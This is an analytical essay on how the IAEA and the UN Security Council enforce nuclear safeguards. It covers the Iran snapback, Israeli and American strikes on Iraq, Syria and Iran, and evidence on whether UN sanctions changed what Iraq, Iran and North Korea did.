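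Governments that accept the snapback can freeze assets and stop arms shipments on the Council's authority, but Russia, the country most likely to sell Iran weapons, does not recognize the restored sanctions. The Council's sanctions committee cannot add new front companies or shipowners to its list, which dates from before the JCPOA, and no UN body investigates violations. The sanctions now work much like a coalition's, with a stronger legal basis.

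### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Years before the JCPOA, Pierre Goldschmidt, the former IAEA safeguards chief, proposed a broader way to make the Council's response automatic. He wanted the Council to adopt a standing resolution under Chapter VII that applied to every state. Any state the IAEA found in non-compliance would have to give inspectors wider access than its safeguards agreement required and suspend enrichment and reprocessing until the Agency was satisfied. If the state then left the NPT, its nuclear material and equipment would remain under safeguards.

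| | Snapback | Goldschmidt's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Iran | Any state in non-compliance |
| What triggers it | A complaint by one party to the JCPOA | A finding by the IAEA |
| What follows | Earlier sanctions return | Wider inspections and a suspension of sensitive work |
| How long it lasts | Ten years | Indefinitely |

Goldschmidt's trigger would have been fairer, because a finding needs a majority on the Board and a technical report from the inspectors. It would also have been faster. The Council took ten months to act on the 2005 finding against Iran and never acted on the one against Syria, whereas a standing resolution would have placed binding obligations on both states immediately. Either state could still have refused to comply, and the Council would then have needed to agree on any serious punishment.

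The Council never adopted Goldschmidt's proposal. In resolution 1887 of September 2009, it said that it "will determine" whether a case of non-compliance threatens international peace, so it would still decide each case itself. The permanent members had good reason to prefer this, because Goldschmidt was asking them to give up the veto permanently, in cases they could not foresee, some of which might involve their own allies. In 2015 they gave it up for only ten years and only over Iran, whose case they knew well, in return for a deal they all wanted.

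Many other governments were wary of letting the Council write general rules for every state, as it had done in 2004 with resolution 1540, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. An automatic penalty might also have made the Board more reluctant to find non-compliance, since governors already hesitated when a finding meant only that the Council would discuss the matter.

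## Military strikes in place of Council enforcement: Iraq, Syria and Iran

Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 it attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. Each attack came before the Board of Governors had reported the case at issue to the Security Council. Defenders of the strikes argue, often rightly, that the Council would have done nothing anyway. In Iran, the bombing ended the inspections the IAEA had used to track how much enriched uranium the country held.

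### Osirak and resolution 487

Osirak was a research reactor that France was building for Iraq at Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted safeguards on the reactor, but Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for bombs. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up, Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician.

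Twelve days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 487. The resolution condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole safeguards system, and declared that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also called on Israel, which has never joined the NPT, to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. The United States voted in favour after negotiating a text without sanctions. Israel paid Iraq nothing and kept its facilities closed to inspectors. The IAEA's General Conference went slightly further that September by suspending technical assistance to Israel.

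Supporters of the strike believe it kept Saddam from having a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked Israel's air force commander in 1981 for making that war easier. Scholars of the Iraqi programme are more doubtful. Dan Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osirak*, argues that the reactor was a poor source of plutonium for weapons, partly because French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching it. He concludes that the attack did not delay Iraq much and may have made Saddam more determined to get a bomb.

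Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) finds that the strike had mixed effects. She argues that Iraq had been drifting towards the option of a bomb before 1981 but had no organised weapons programme. The attack prompted it to start one in secret. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but a decade later the country was close to being able to build a weapon.

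The disagreement is partly about what Saddam would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor, which archival evidence cannot settle. The effect on the IAEA is clearer. To make plutonium at Osirak, Iraq would have had to deceive inspectors and French staff who knew the site, but it could build the enrichment plant at Tarmiya without doing so because no inspector went there until 1991. The strike gained time, but the Gulf War and the intrusive inspections that followed it stopped the secret programme.

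### The Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. American intelligence later judged it to be a reactor built with North Korean help, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. Neither Israel nor the United States had told the IAEA about the site before the attack, and the Americans did not brief the Agency until April 2008. ElBaradei, then Director General, complained that the Americans had withheld information his inspectors could have checked, and that Israel's use of force had undermined verification.

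Syria cleared the site, obstructed the investigation and denied that it had done any undeclared nuclear work. The Board did not find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council until June 2011. The Council discussed the report behind closed doors the following month and took no action.

Syria began to cooperate only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In August 2026 the new authorities took inspectors to Dair Alzour and to a second site, whose location the Agency has not disclosed. Grossi said the reactor had been nearly complete and could have produced material for nuclear weapons (Zappei, 2026, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*). On 9 September the Board decided by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance.

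Israel achieved its immediate aim in Syria, since the reactor never ran and Assad did not rebuild it. But a reactor is only part of a weapons programme. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, reports that the Agency found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in Syria, mostly in fuel rods. Syria had made the reactor's fuel itself. Making a bomb from natural uranium requires a reactor or an enrichment plant, but this stock stayed outside safeguards for nineteen years after the strike, through a long civil war. Farrey (2026), in *Syria*, told the Board that Britain still wants to know where the material came from.

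The Syrian case ended as Romania's did, when a new government chose to disclose what the old one had hidden. The bombing had removed the most dangerous facility but had not produced an account of the rest, and the Council had failed to achieve either. Syria was also an unusually easy target because it depended on foreign help and a single reactor. Iraq had the engineers and money to start again by another method, and Iran had far more of both, as well as two decades of experience with centrifuges.

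### The finding against Iran and the attack of June 2025

The Board's finding of 12 June 2025 concerned uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. In the resolution's preamble, the Board recalled five earlier resolutions, going back to June 2020, that had called on Iran to cooperate. It also regretted that Iran had "sanitized" locations, failed to explain the particles credibly and not said where the nuclear material or contaminated equipment had gone (IAEA, 2025). Western officials suspect that the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran denies ever having had such a programme.

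Within hours of the vote, Iran announced that it would open another enrichment plant. Early the next day Israel began bombing, and on 22 June American forces hit the plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The fighting stopped two days later. Iranian officials accused Grossi of helping to justify the attack. Israel must have planned the operation long before the vote, and the Board had not authorised any attack. Grossi said during the war that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. But the timing was bad for the Agency, because an adverse finding now looked to Iran like a prelude to air strikes.

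The IAEA's documents show only one finding of non-compliance against Iran in 2025 and 2026, made in June 2025. In its resolution of 10 June 2026, published as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board "recalls" that finding and regrets that Iran has not corrected its non-compliance over the past 12 months. It also calls inspectors' lack of access a matter of compliance, but does not make a second finding on that basis. Two accounts confuse the date. The Arms Control Association places the finding in June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites, while IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) mentions findings in both years.

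| Date | For–against–abstaining | What the Board did | Report to the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Found Iran in non-compliance | Postponed |
| 20 November 2025 | 19–3–12 | Demanded information on the uranium stock and the bombed sites | Postponed |
| 10 June 2026 | 21–3–10 | Recalled the finding and called for full information and access without delay | Postponed |
| 9 September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Repeated its call on Iran to correct the non-compliance | Requested |

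The Board adopted its June 2025 finding of non-compliance before the attacks began and based it on Iran's conduct since 2019. In September 2026, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that Iran had not been in non-compliance and that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks. That cannot be true of the June 2025 finding, but his argument fits the newer complaints about access better.

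### What the IAEA can no longer verify

Inspectors measure a country's uranium, seal it, film it and check the seals so that they don't have to weigh the entire stock at every visit. They call the resulting record "continuity of knowledge". If that record is broken, they have to find and measure the material again. If some is missing, they may be unable to tell whether an explosion scattered it or somebody moved it.

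Before the June 2025 attacks, the Agency put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Murphy reports that the IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms of it remain at one site, but the Agency has not been able to check this and does not know what happened to the rest. UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political affairs chief, dated the loss of continuity to the 2026 war when she briefed the Council in July 2026. However, the Agency's own reports date it to June 2025.

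The verification gap now covers much more than one stockpile. In its annual safeguards report for 2025, the Agency could not draw a conclusion about the nuclear material that Iran had previously declared. Iran has given no access to its four declared enrichment plants since the first attacks. The fourth, at Isfahan, is the most difficult for the Agency because Iran has never disclosed its exact location. Farrey (2026) complained about this on behalf of the United States and the E3 in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*.

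The Agency can still observe the damaged facilities from outside. On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the Council that the Agency had seen no sign since June 2025 of Iran repairing or rebuilding them. This is the best evidence that the strikes set Iran's enrichment back, but it is limited, because a government that wanted to finish enriching 60 per cent uranium would not need to restore Natanz. Most of the enrichment work is already done, and a small plant in a building that no inspector has seen might be enough to complete it.

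### The war of 2026 and the report to the Council

The Cairo agreement of September 2025 was meant to let inspectors return to the bombed sites, but Iran formally cancelled it after the Board's November resolution (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and their targets included nuclear facilities. President Trump said one of his main reasons was to keep Iran from being able to develop nuclear weapons, although he also insisted that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the programme. France, Germany and the United Kingdom told the Board in March that they had taken no part in the strikes, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran* (2026). A ceasefire was fragile by June, and new strikes followed in July. In the week of the September Board meeting,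 American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran hit American targets in Jordan.

Inspections shrank further during the war. Iran let inspectors into the Russian-built power plant at Bushehr at the start of June 2026 but repeatedly delayed visits to other sites, as the United States and the E3 complained in a joint statement that month (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). It did not let inspectors into any site from then until September.

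The four governments gave the Board a legal reason to report Iran as well as a political one. When they introduced the resolution, in a September statement published by the UK government, they said the Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance. The Board had put this off when it made the original finding, again in September and November 2025, and again in March and June 2026. They said each delay had given Iran time to cooperate, but Iran had cooperated less. The resolution, they said, had "one narrow purpose", to fulfil the Board's own duty, and did not rule out a diplomatic settlement.

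On 9 September, the same day it closed the Syrian case, the Board voted for the report by 23 votes to three. Russia, China and Niger voted against, eight states abstained, and one could not vote because it had not paid its contributions. Baghaei pointed out that about a third of the Board had withheld support. Even so, the original finding had received only 19 votes in favour, though some of the members had changed since then.

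Iran had threatened to retaliate if the resolution passed, but its mission's first reaction did not mention any retaliation. In *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, Gauquelin and Zappei (2026) quote Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, as calling the report "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any pressure in the Council. Massoud quotes Russia's ambassador as saying the next day that Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances".

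Six Council members (Bahrain, Denmark, France, Latvia, the United Kingdom and the United States) called the meeting of 27 October, and Russia and China failed to prevent it. Iran's deputy ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, criticized the Council at the meeting for its silence about what he called "wars of aggression against Iran" (Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026)). The American veto ruled out any Council action against the attackers, as it had over Iraq in 2003.

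At the Board's next meeting, on 19 November, Grossi reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the United States and the E3 accused Iran of "stonewalling" and again asked it to let inspectors return. Bushehr was slightly more than the Agency had been allowed to see over the summer, so this report to the Council, unlike the one in 2006, had not led Iran to reduce access. But Iran had little access left to withdraw by then, and no one expects to find the missing uranium at an undamaged power reactor.

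### Whether inspectors can work in a country under attack

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September that giving inspectors safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". In June he had said more broadly that the attacks and continuing threats had destroyed the "legal, technical, and operational foundations" for normal safeguards. Newsday quotes him as objecting that the Board's resolution treated Iran "as if nothing had happened". He also said that Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility.

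The Western governments acknowledged that safety concerns had affected inspections, but replied that, according to the Agency, no technical or nuclear safety problem now prevented access, and that inspectors could return at short notice. They added that a state may never suspend its safeguards agreement, a position Grossi shares.

Najafi has a point about the danger, because a site free of radiation hazards can still be at risk of attack. The United States was one of the governments telling Iran that inspectors could return safely, but it was also one of the two whose attacks had made the sites unsafe. It could have tested whether Iran's objection was sincere by offering to suspend strikes around an inspection.

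But danger at the sites does not explain why Iran has withheld information. It could send the Agency an account of its uranium, or the address of the Isfahan plant, without anyone entering a ruined tunnel. Iran would reasonably fear that the information could reach the governments that bombed it. That is a serious security concern and a reason to refuse, but it does not make Iran unable to comply. President Masoud Pezeshkian also weakened the claim that compliance is impossible when he said on 24 September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. If Iran can offer inspections in a negotiation, they are possible, at least once the fighting stops.

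### The legal case for the strikes

A finding of non-compliance gives no state permission to use force. Without the Council's authorisation, the attackers had to rely on self-defence, which Article 51 of the UN Charter allows "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also act against a clearly imminent attack, but fewer accept a right to destroy a capability that an enemy might use years later.

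Israel claimed self-defence in 1981, but the Security Council rejected the claim in resolution 487. The American ambassador explained that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. In 2025 Israel argued that Iran's nuclear and missile programmes together posed an immediate threat to its existence. Its defenders added that the two countries were already at war, so Israel needed no new justification for hitting a military target. They cited the missile and air attacks the two countries had exchanged in 2024 and Iran's arming of groups that were fighting Israel. The United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel.

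The international lawyer Marko Milanovic (2025), in *Is Israel's Use of Force Against Iran Justified by Self-Defence?*, concluded that the attack was illegal unless Israel could produce much stronger evidence than it had made public. No one had shown that Iran had decided to build a bomb, let alone use one. The argument that Israel and Iran were already at war is stronger, but it would allow a state to resume hostilities months after the last exchange of fire, at a time of its choosing and against a programme that had not been part of the fighting.

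In non-binding resolutions of 1985 and 1990, the IAEA's General Conference of member states treated armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of the UN Charter and the IAEA Statute. Grossi reminded governments of both resolutions on the day Israel attacked. Israel can argue that Iran's facilities were not peaceful, but the IAEA had not found that they were military, and the bombing made the question harder to investigate.

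The strikes on Iran were probably unlawful, and the legal case for the second war is weaker if Trump was right that the first had destroyed Iran's nuclear programme. The Council condemned Israel's strike on Iraq in 1981, but it has not condemned the attacks on Iran. The United States took part in those attacks and could veto a resolution condemning them.

### Force as a substitute for the Council

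The case for military action rests on the Council's failures. It let the report on Syria lapse, and it could not have agreed on new penalties for Iran in 2025. A government that believes its neighbour is close to a bomb may not think it can wait for a resolution, which needs nine votes and no veto. Force can also achieve things that sanctions cannot. It permanently removed Syria's reactor, which had stood in territory that Islamic State later captured.

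This argument assumes that the attacker has correctly identified the danger, and nobody outside its government checks that before the attack. Israel seems to have been right about Syria, but the United States was wrong about Iraq in 2003. The IAEA could have provided that check, but it had no chance to examine the evidence before Israel bombed Syria, and its findings in Iraq did not prevent the invasion.

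Strikes on safeguarded sites also affect what other governments are willing to declare. A state that complies with its safeguards agreement gives the Agency the location and design of every nuclear facility, and in Iran the declared plants at Natanz and Fordow were among the first targets. The plant whose location Iran withheld may have been safer because it was undisclosed. Other governments with something to hide could conclude that openness with inspectors is dangerous, although the states most likely to think so are also the least likely to have been open before.

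The bombing was only one cause of the loss of inspections in Iran. Iran had stopped applying the additional protocol in February 2021, removed cameras the following year and evaded questions about the uranium traces throughout. But until June 2025 inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants and measuring their output, and the Agency could report Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent to a tenth of a kilogram.

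Force and inspections worked better together in Iraq after 1991, because the defeated government had accepted intrusive inspections as part of a ceasefire. The attacks on Iran produced no such agreement. Airstrikes can destroy centrifuges, but counting the uranium requires someone to enter the tunnels. In November 2026, after two rounds of strikes, the United States was still asking Iran to let the IAEA conduct that count.

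## Whether UN sanctions changed what states did

UN sanctions have rarely made a government give up a nuclear programme. More often they have slowed the programme or made it more expensive, and the fear of sanctions may have kept some governments from starting one. United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017) distinguishes between sanctions that coerce a government into changing its behaviour, constrain it from continuing a banned activity, or signal that it has violated an international norm. The Security Council pursued all three aims against Iran. It ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, banned the sale of parts it needed for enrichment, and showed other governments that secret enrichment led to penalties.

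### How researchers score sanctions

Between 2009 and 2014, the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than fifty scholars and officials, studied the UN's targeted sanctions. *Targeted Sanctions*, from the Graduate Institute in Geneva, describes the resulting database, which covers 23 sets of sanctions since 1991, divided into 63 episodes. A new episode usually begins when a Council resolution changes the type, target or purpose of the sanctions. The researchers judged the sanctions' results as of 1 January 2014.

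In its codebook, the Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019) gives each episode two scores for each aim. The first, from 1 to 5, measures the outcome. For coercion, 1 means the target ignored the Council, 3 means it made significant concessions, and 5 means it met all the main demands. The second, from 0 to 5, measures how much UN sanctions contributed to the outcome compared with diplomacy, force and other governments' sanctions. A 3 means UN sanctions reinforced other measures, and a 5 means they were the most important factor.

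| Outcome | Contribution of UN sanctions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 3 or more | Effective |
| 3 | 3 or more | Mixed |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 2 or less | Ineffective |
| 1 or 2 | Any | Ineffective |

Under these rules, if a government dismantles its weapons programme mainly because another country has threatened to invade, the sanctions count as ineffective.

Thomas Biersteker, who leads the project, and the economist van Bergeijk report in a chapter of *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* that UN sanctions were effective 10 per cent of the time when they aimed to coerce and 27 per cent of the time when they aimed to constrain or signal. Of the almost 200 cases in an older database from the Peterson Institute, an economics research centre in Washington, sanctions succeeded in about one in three.

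The gap between 10 per cent for coercion and 27 per cent for constraint partly reflects how the scales are defined. A target scores 4 for coercion only if it meets most of the Council's demands, but it can score 4 for constraint if its costs rise, it makes minor changes of strategy and it admits to some difficulty. It can score 4 for signalling without changing its behaviour. The results therefore do not prove that sanctions are nearly three times better at constraining governments than at coercing them.

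These figures are also a weak guide to nuclear cases. Most of the 23 sets of sanctions dealt with civil wars, coups or terrorism, and 10 per cent of 63 episodes is only about six. The data end five weeks after Iran's interim nuclear deal, before the JCPOA and more than two years before the Council began to cut off North Korea's export earnings.

Biersteker and van Bergeijk also report that sanctions in the Peterson data succeeded close to half the time when the target's trade with the governments imposing them exceeded a tenth of its economy. About 40 per cent of the successes came in the first year, while some 60 per cent of the failures had lasted more than three years. Biersteker and van Bergeijk explain that targets adapt by finding new suppliers and moving workers and capital into other industries. If so, the Council gave Iran time to adapt by spreading its four sanctions resolutions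 over three and a half years. Another possible explanation is that governments that are easy to coerce give in early, so the sanctions that last for years are mostly those against governments that were always likely to resist.

### The programmes that never started

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, applied similar reasoning to the period before sanctions begin. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) he studied American sanctions, which became a credible threat when Congress passed legislation in the late 1970s. He found that since then the sanctions had failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but had deterred governments from starting new ones.

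Miller argues that governments consider the likely penalty before they start a nuclear weapons program. A government that depends on the United States for trade or protection has a lot to lose, so it usually doesn't start one. The governments that go ahead tend to be isolated and have less to lose. As a result, the United States mainly sanctions the governments least likely to yield.

Suppose that 40 governments would start a weapons programme if they faced no risk of sanctions. These figures are invented:

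| | Dependent on trade | Isolated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would start without the threat | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Stay out because of the threat | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Start anyway and face sanctions | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Give up under sanctions | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The threat of sanctions and the sanctions themselves together stopped 29 of the 40 programmes, or 73 per cent. Where sanctions were imposed, they succeeded in 2 of 13 cases, or 15 per cent. This lower rate reflects a selection effect, because sanctions were imposed only where the threat had already failed.

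The success rate would also be 2 in 13 if only 13 governments had ever wanted a bomb and the threat of sanctions had deterred none of them. A low success rate is therefore compatible with strong deterrence but is not evidence of it. Miller had to look for that evidence among governments that never faced sanctions. He compared countries between 1950 and 2000 and examined South Korea and Taiwan, both of which relied on American protection and abandoned weapons work under American pressure.

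Other scholars have mostly accepted the argument. ISSF, a forum for research on international security, published a roundtable on Miller's later book in which Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on American sanctions "convincing and supported by a significant body of evidence". The main difficulty is that other things also changed after the late 1970s, as more states joined the NPT and exporters tightened their controls on nuclear technology. Countries that depend on the United States often have its military protection too, which gives them less need for a bomb.

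Miller's finding is harder to extend to the Security Council. Before 2006 the Council had imposed sanctions over a nuclear programme only on Iraq, which had also invaded its neighbour, so data ending in 2000 provide almost no evidence about whether governments fear a UN response. UN sanctions could in principle deter states that do not depend on the United States but do need trade with China or Russia, but only if those states believed that China and Russia would vote for the sanctions and enforce them.

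Civil nuclear power may add to the deterrent. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a state with power reactors attracts more monitoring and is more vulnerable to sanctions. Many such states buy their fuel and equipment abroad, but Iran was less vulnerable in this respect because it had learned to enrich its own uranium.

### Iraq: an embargo with and without inspectors

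The Council's embargo on Iraq, imposed in August 1990, is the best evidence that UN sanctions can constrain a nuclear programme. It is not in the Consortium's database because it covered nearly all trade. Inspectors deserve most of the credit until 1998, because they destroyed the equipment and monitored the sites. But Iraq admitted no inspectors with special powers from December 1998 to November 2002, and the Iraq Survey Group found that it still did not restart its nuclear weapons programme.

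The main constraints left in those four years were the embargo and the threat of air strikes, and the evidence does not show how much each one mattered. Saddam Hussein may have been waiting for the embargo to end, as the Survey Group believed. Even if he was, the embargo had delayed him, although his growing income from smuggling and kickbacks suggests that the delay would not have lasted forever.

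The embargo was less effective at making Iraq cooperate, partly because Iraq could not be sure that disarming would end it. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said she disagreed with governments that thought Iraq's compliance on weapons should be enough to lift the sanctions.

The embargo hurt ordinary Iraqis most. It cut off nearly all of Iraq's export income, and water and power systems damaged by coalition bombing went without spare parts for years. A programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine did not bring in supplies until 1997. According to Biersteker and van Bergeijk, authoritarian governments can shift the losses from sanctions onto their opponents and reward their supporters, as happened in Iraq.

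The best-known estimate of deaths from the sanctions on Iraq, half a million children, is probably wrong, though Iraqis did suffer hardship. Campaigners drew the figure from a survey published in 1999 by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, in which child mortality in central and southern Iraq had more than doubled. In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the survey, because several surveys after the 2003 invasion found no such rise.

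The suffering in Iraq helped persuade the Council to use targeted sanctions instead. These were easier to defend but put less pressure on governments, and the Council never tried to stop Iran from selling oil.

### Iran: UN and national sanctions together

| Period | UN sanctions | Other sanctions | Crude oil exports (barrels a day) | Economy | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2009 | Three resolutions with sanctions | American pressure on foreign banks | About 2.5 million | Growing in most years | From ten linked centrifuges to several thousand |
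| 2010–2011 | Resolution 1929 | American and European limits on energy investment | About 2.5 million | Growing | 8,500 centrifuges at Natanz in mid-2010 |
| 2012–2013 | Nothing new | European oil embargo; American penalties for banks and buyers | 1.1 million in 2013 | Shrinking | About 19,000 centrifuges by late 2013 |
| 2016–2017 | Mostly lifted | Nuclear-related sanctions lifted | About 2 million | Growing | JCPOA limit of 5,060 centrifuges |
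| 2018 to mid-2025 | None on the nuclear programme | American sanctions restored | Below 500,000 in 2020; about 1.5 million by 2024 | Recession, then recovery | Up to 60 per cent from 2021 |
| Since September 2025 | Restored, but disputed | American sanctions and blockade, with a pause in 2026 | Five-year low by June 2026 | Damaged by war | IAEA unable to verify |

Export figures after 2018 are estimates, because Iran conceals much of the trade.

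Iran's oil exports held up through all the UN resolutions, then fell by more than half in 2012 and 2013. By then the European Union had stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States was penalising foreign banks that handled payments for it. US Treasury Secretary Jack Lew said in 2015 that Iran's economy had shrunk by 9 per cent in the two years to March 2014. The UN sanctions did not directly cause these declines, and nobody can measure how much less Western governments would have done without the support of resolution 1929.

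Iran's centrifuge count more than doubled while the sanctions were at their harshest, but some evidence suggests that sanctions slowed the programme. The UN's experts on Iran reported in 2012 that sanctions were delaying purchases of some critical items. Sabotage also slowed the work, most famously through Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. A low centrifuge count in those years could have resulted from either sanctions or sabotage.

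The best argument that sanctions coerced Iran is that it accepted the JCPOA after its economy contracted. Iranians had elected Hassan Rouhani in 2013 partly because he promised to get the sanctions lifted. But the six governments negotiating with Iran also gave up the Council's central demand and let Iran continue enriching uranium. On the Consortium's scale, Iran's limits on enrichment would probably score 3, for significant concessions, and UN sanctions would score about 3, for reinforcing other measures, which would make the overall result "mixed".

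The United States provided a rough test in 2018, when it restored its own sanctions while the UN's remained lifted. Iran's oil exports fell even further than in 2013, so the United States did not need the Council to inflict serious economic damage. But this time Iran expanded its enrichment instead of limiting it. Most of the world had backed the offer of relief in 2013. By restoring sanctions, the United States had abandoned a deal that Iran was keeping, which gave Iran little reason to trust another promise. The comparison suggests that economic damage alone does not produce concessions, but too much else had changed to isolate the effect of the Council's support.

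#### The sanctions restored in 2025

UN sanctions returned in September 2025, only five months before the war that began in February 2026. The rial fell to a record low as they returned, and protests over the economy spread across Iran that winter. But the currency had been falling for years, Israel and the United States had bombed the country in June 2025, and American sanctions had never stopped. Iran made no nuclear concession in those five months, and in November it cancelled its inspection agreement with the IAEA.

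The war makes later figures even harder to interpret. *US waiver throws Iran oil exports a lifeline after five-year low* (Gnana, 2026) describes a wartime collapse in exports, with China the only major customer. On 14 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the fighting, and Washington then suspended its oil sanctions for 60 days. The waiver applied to $9 billion of stranded oil, according to *Iranian crude exports, war, sanctions and signs of a fragile recovery* (Jassem, 2026). *What US sanctions relief on Iranian oil means for global energy market* (Iran Herald, 2026) reports that 6.79 million barrels left the Gulf in the week of 15 June, or just under a million a day. The UN sanctions had not changed, so American decisions and the fighting account for these swings.

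The relief did not last. In mid-August President Trump was threatening harsher measures, and Hafezi (2026) reported in *Battered by war, Iran's rulers wary of more economic pain and unrest* that Iran's leaders feared more hardship would set off unrest. Bank Sepah's London subsidiary collapsed at the end of November. The Council had frozen the bank's assets in 2007, so the restored UN sanctions may have contributed. In *Will ever-tightening economic squeeze force Iran to make concessions?*, Gornall (2026) links the failure to Washington's campaign to isolate Iran financially and reports analysts' warnings that hardship could lead to more regional disruption instead of compromise.

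The restored sanctions may make a deal harder to reach. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) notes that economic relief for Iran depends partly on a divided Security Council. The United States can suspend its own sanctions in a day, but lifting the UN's now requires a resolution that Britain or France could veto. Shalal and Gardner (2026), in *Analysis-Undoing the 'tangled nest' of Iran sanctions won't be easy or quick*, add that American law and cautious private companies could delay lasting relief for years.

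Sanctions coerce a government only if it expects them to end when it complies. Miller (2019) recommends making relief prompt and meaningful, and putting the nuclear issue ahead of other disputes. Sabatini and Isard (2025), writing for the research institute Chatham House, likewise warn that competing goals and exaggerated language create unrealistic expectations of what sanctions can achieve.

### North Korea: less trade and more warheads

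The economic effect of UN sanctions is clearest in North Korea. South Korea's trade promotion agency estimated that North Korean exports fell from $1.77 billion in 2017 to about $240 million in 2018. Coal, seafood and textiles, which the Council had just banned, disappeared from Chinese customs records. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 4.1 per cent in 2018.

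North Korea also stopped testing nuclear devices and long-range missiles after 2017 and opened talks with the United States. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon in return for the lifting of the main sanctions of 2016 and 2017. He clearly wanted relief, but he had declared his nuclear force complete before he paused the tests, and his offer left out facilities elsewhere. Trump refused, and North Korea was launching short-range missiles again within three months.

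Kim then damaged his country's trade more than the Council had by closing the border in January 2020 to keep out Covid-19. Trade with China fell from about $2.8 billion in 2019 to roughly $320 million in 2021. North Korea still launched more ballistic missiles in 2022 than in any previous year. A government that could impose such losses on its own people was unlikely to give up its weapons because of a cap on oil imports.

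Much of the trade has since returned. Sokolin (2026), in *North Korea-China trade soared to $300M last month ahead of bridge opening*, reports trade of $238 million in August 2026 and $299 million in September, compared with a monthly average of about $420 million in 2017. Trade slumped in October, when imports from China were $206.5 million (Sokolin, 2026, *Fabrics and human wigs drive North Korea-China trade in October*). Wigs have become a leading export because the Council did not ban them. Sokolin and Hou (2026), in *North Korean trade with China rises 3.7% in August*, also found that the August trade included leisure goods that probably violated the sanctions.

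China still enforces some of the rules. Customs officers in the border city of Dandong stopped a truck carrying hidden goods and seized the machines but let household items through (Hou, 2026, *Chinese authorities seize smuggled goods bound for North Korea*). Customs records leave out North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency and its arms sales to Russia, so recorded trade understates its income. Ukrainian military intelligence said in November 2026 that North Korea had temporarily halted some arms deliveries (Bremer, 2026, *Kyiv claims North Korea temporarily halted arms shipments to Russia over dispute*). It attributed the halt to a quarrel with Russia, not to the UN's ban.

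North Korea's arsenal grew under sanctions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had 10 to 20 warheads at the start of 2018 and about 50 in 2025, which is close to Grossi's 2026 estimate. Sanctions may have kept the number down, but no one has a reliable estimate of how many warheads North Korea would have built without them.

The sanctions have also become a much weaker signal, although China and Russia voted for them. *In China, Kim Jong Un showed he can strengthen ties* (O'Carroll, 2026) describes Kim's first state visit to China, at the start of December 2026, as evidence that he can keep good relations with both China and Russia while rapidly expanding his nuclear forces. Six days before the visit, Kim inspected nuclear facilities and called for a wider role for tactical nuclear weapons.

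## Enforcement outside the Security Council

Governments can penalise a state that breaks its safeguards agreement without asking the Security Council. They can stop trading with it, punish foreign companies that still trade with it, withhold nuclear technology and search ships. The IAEA can also stop its own aid. No permanent member can veto these measures, but they work only if the governments imposing them control something the state needs and are willing to withhold it.

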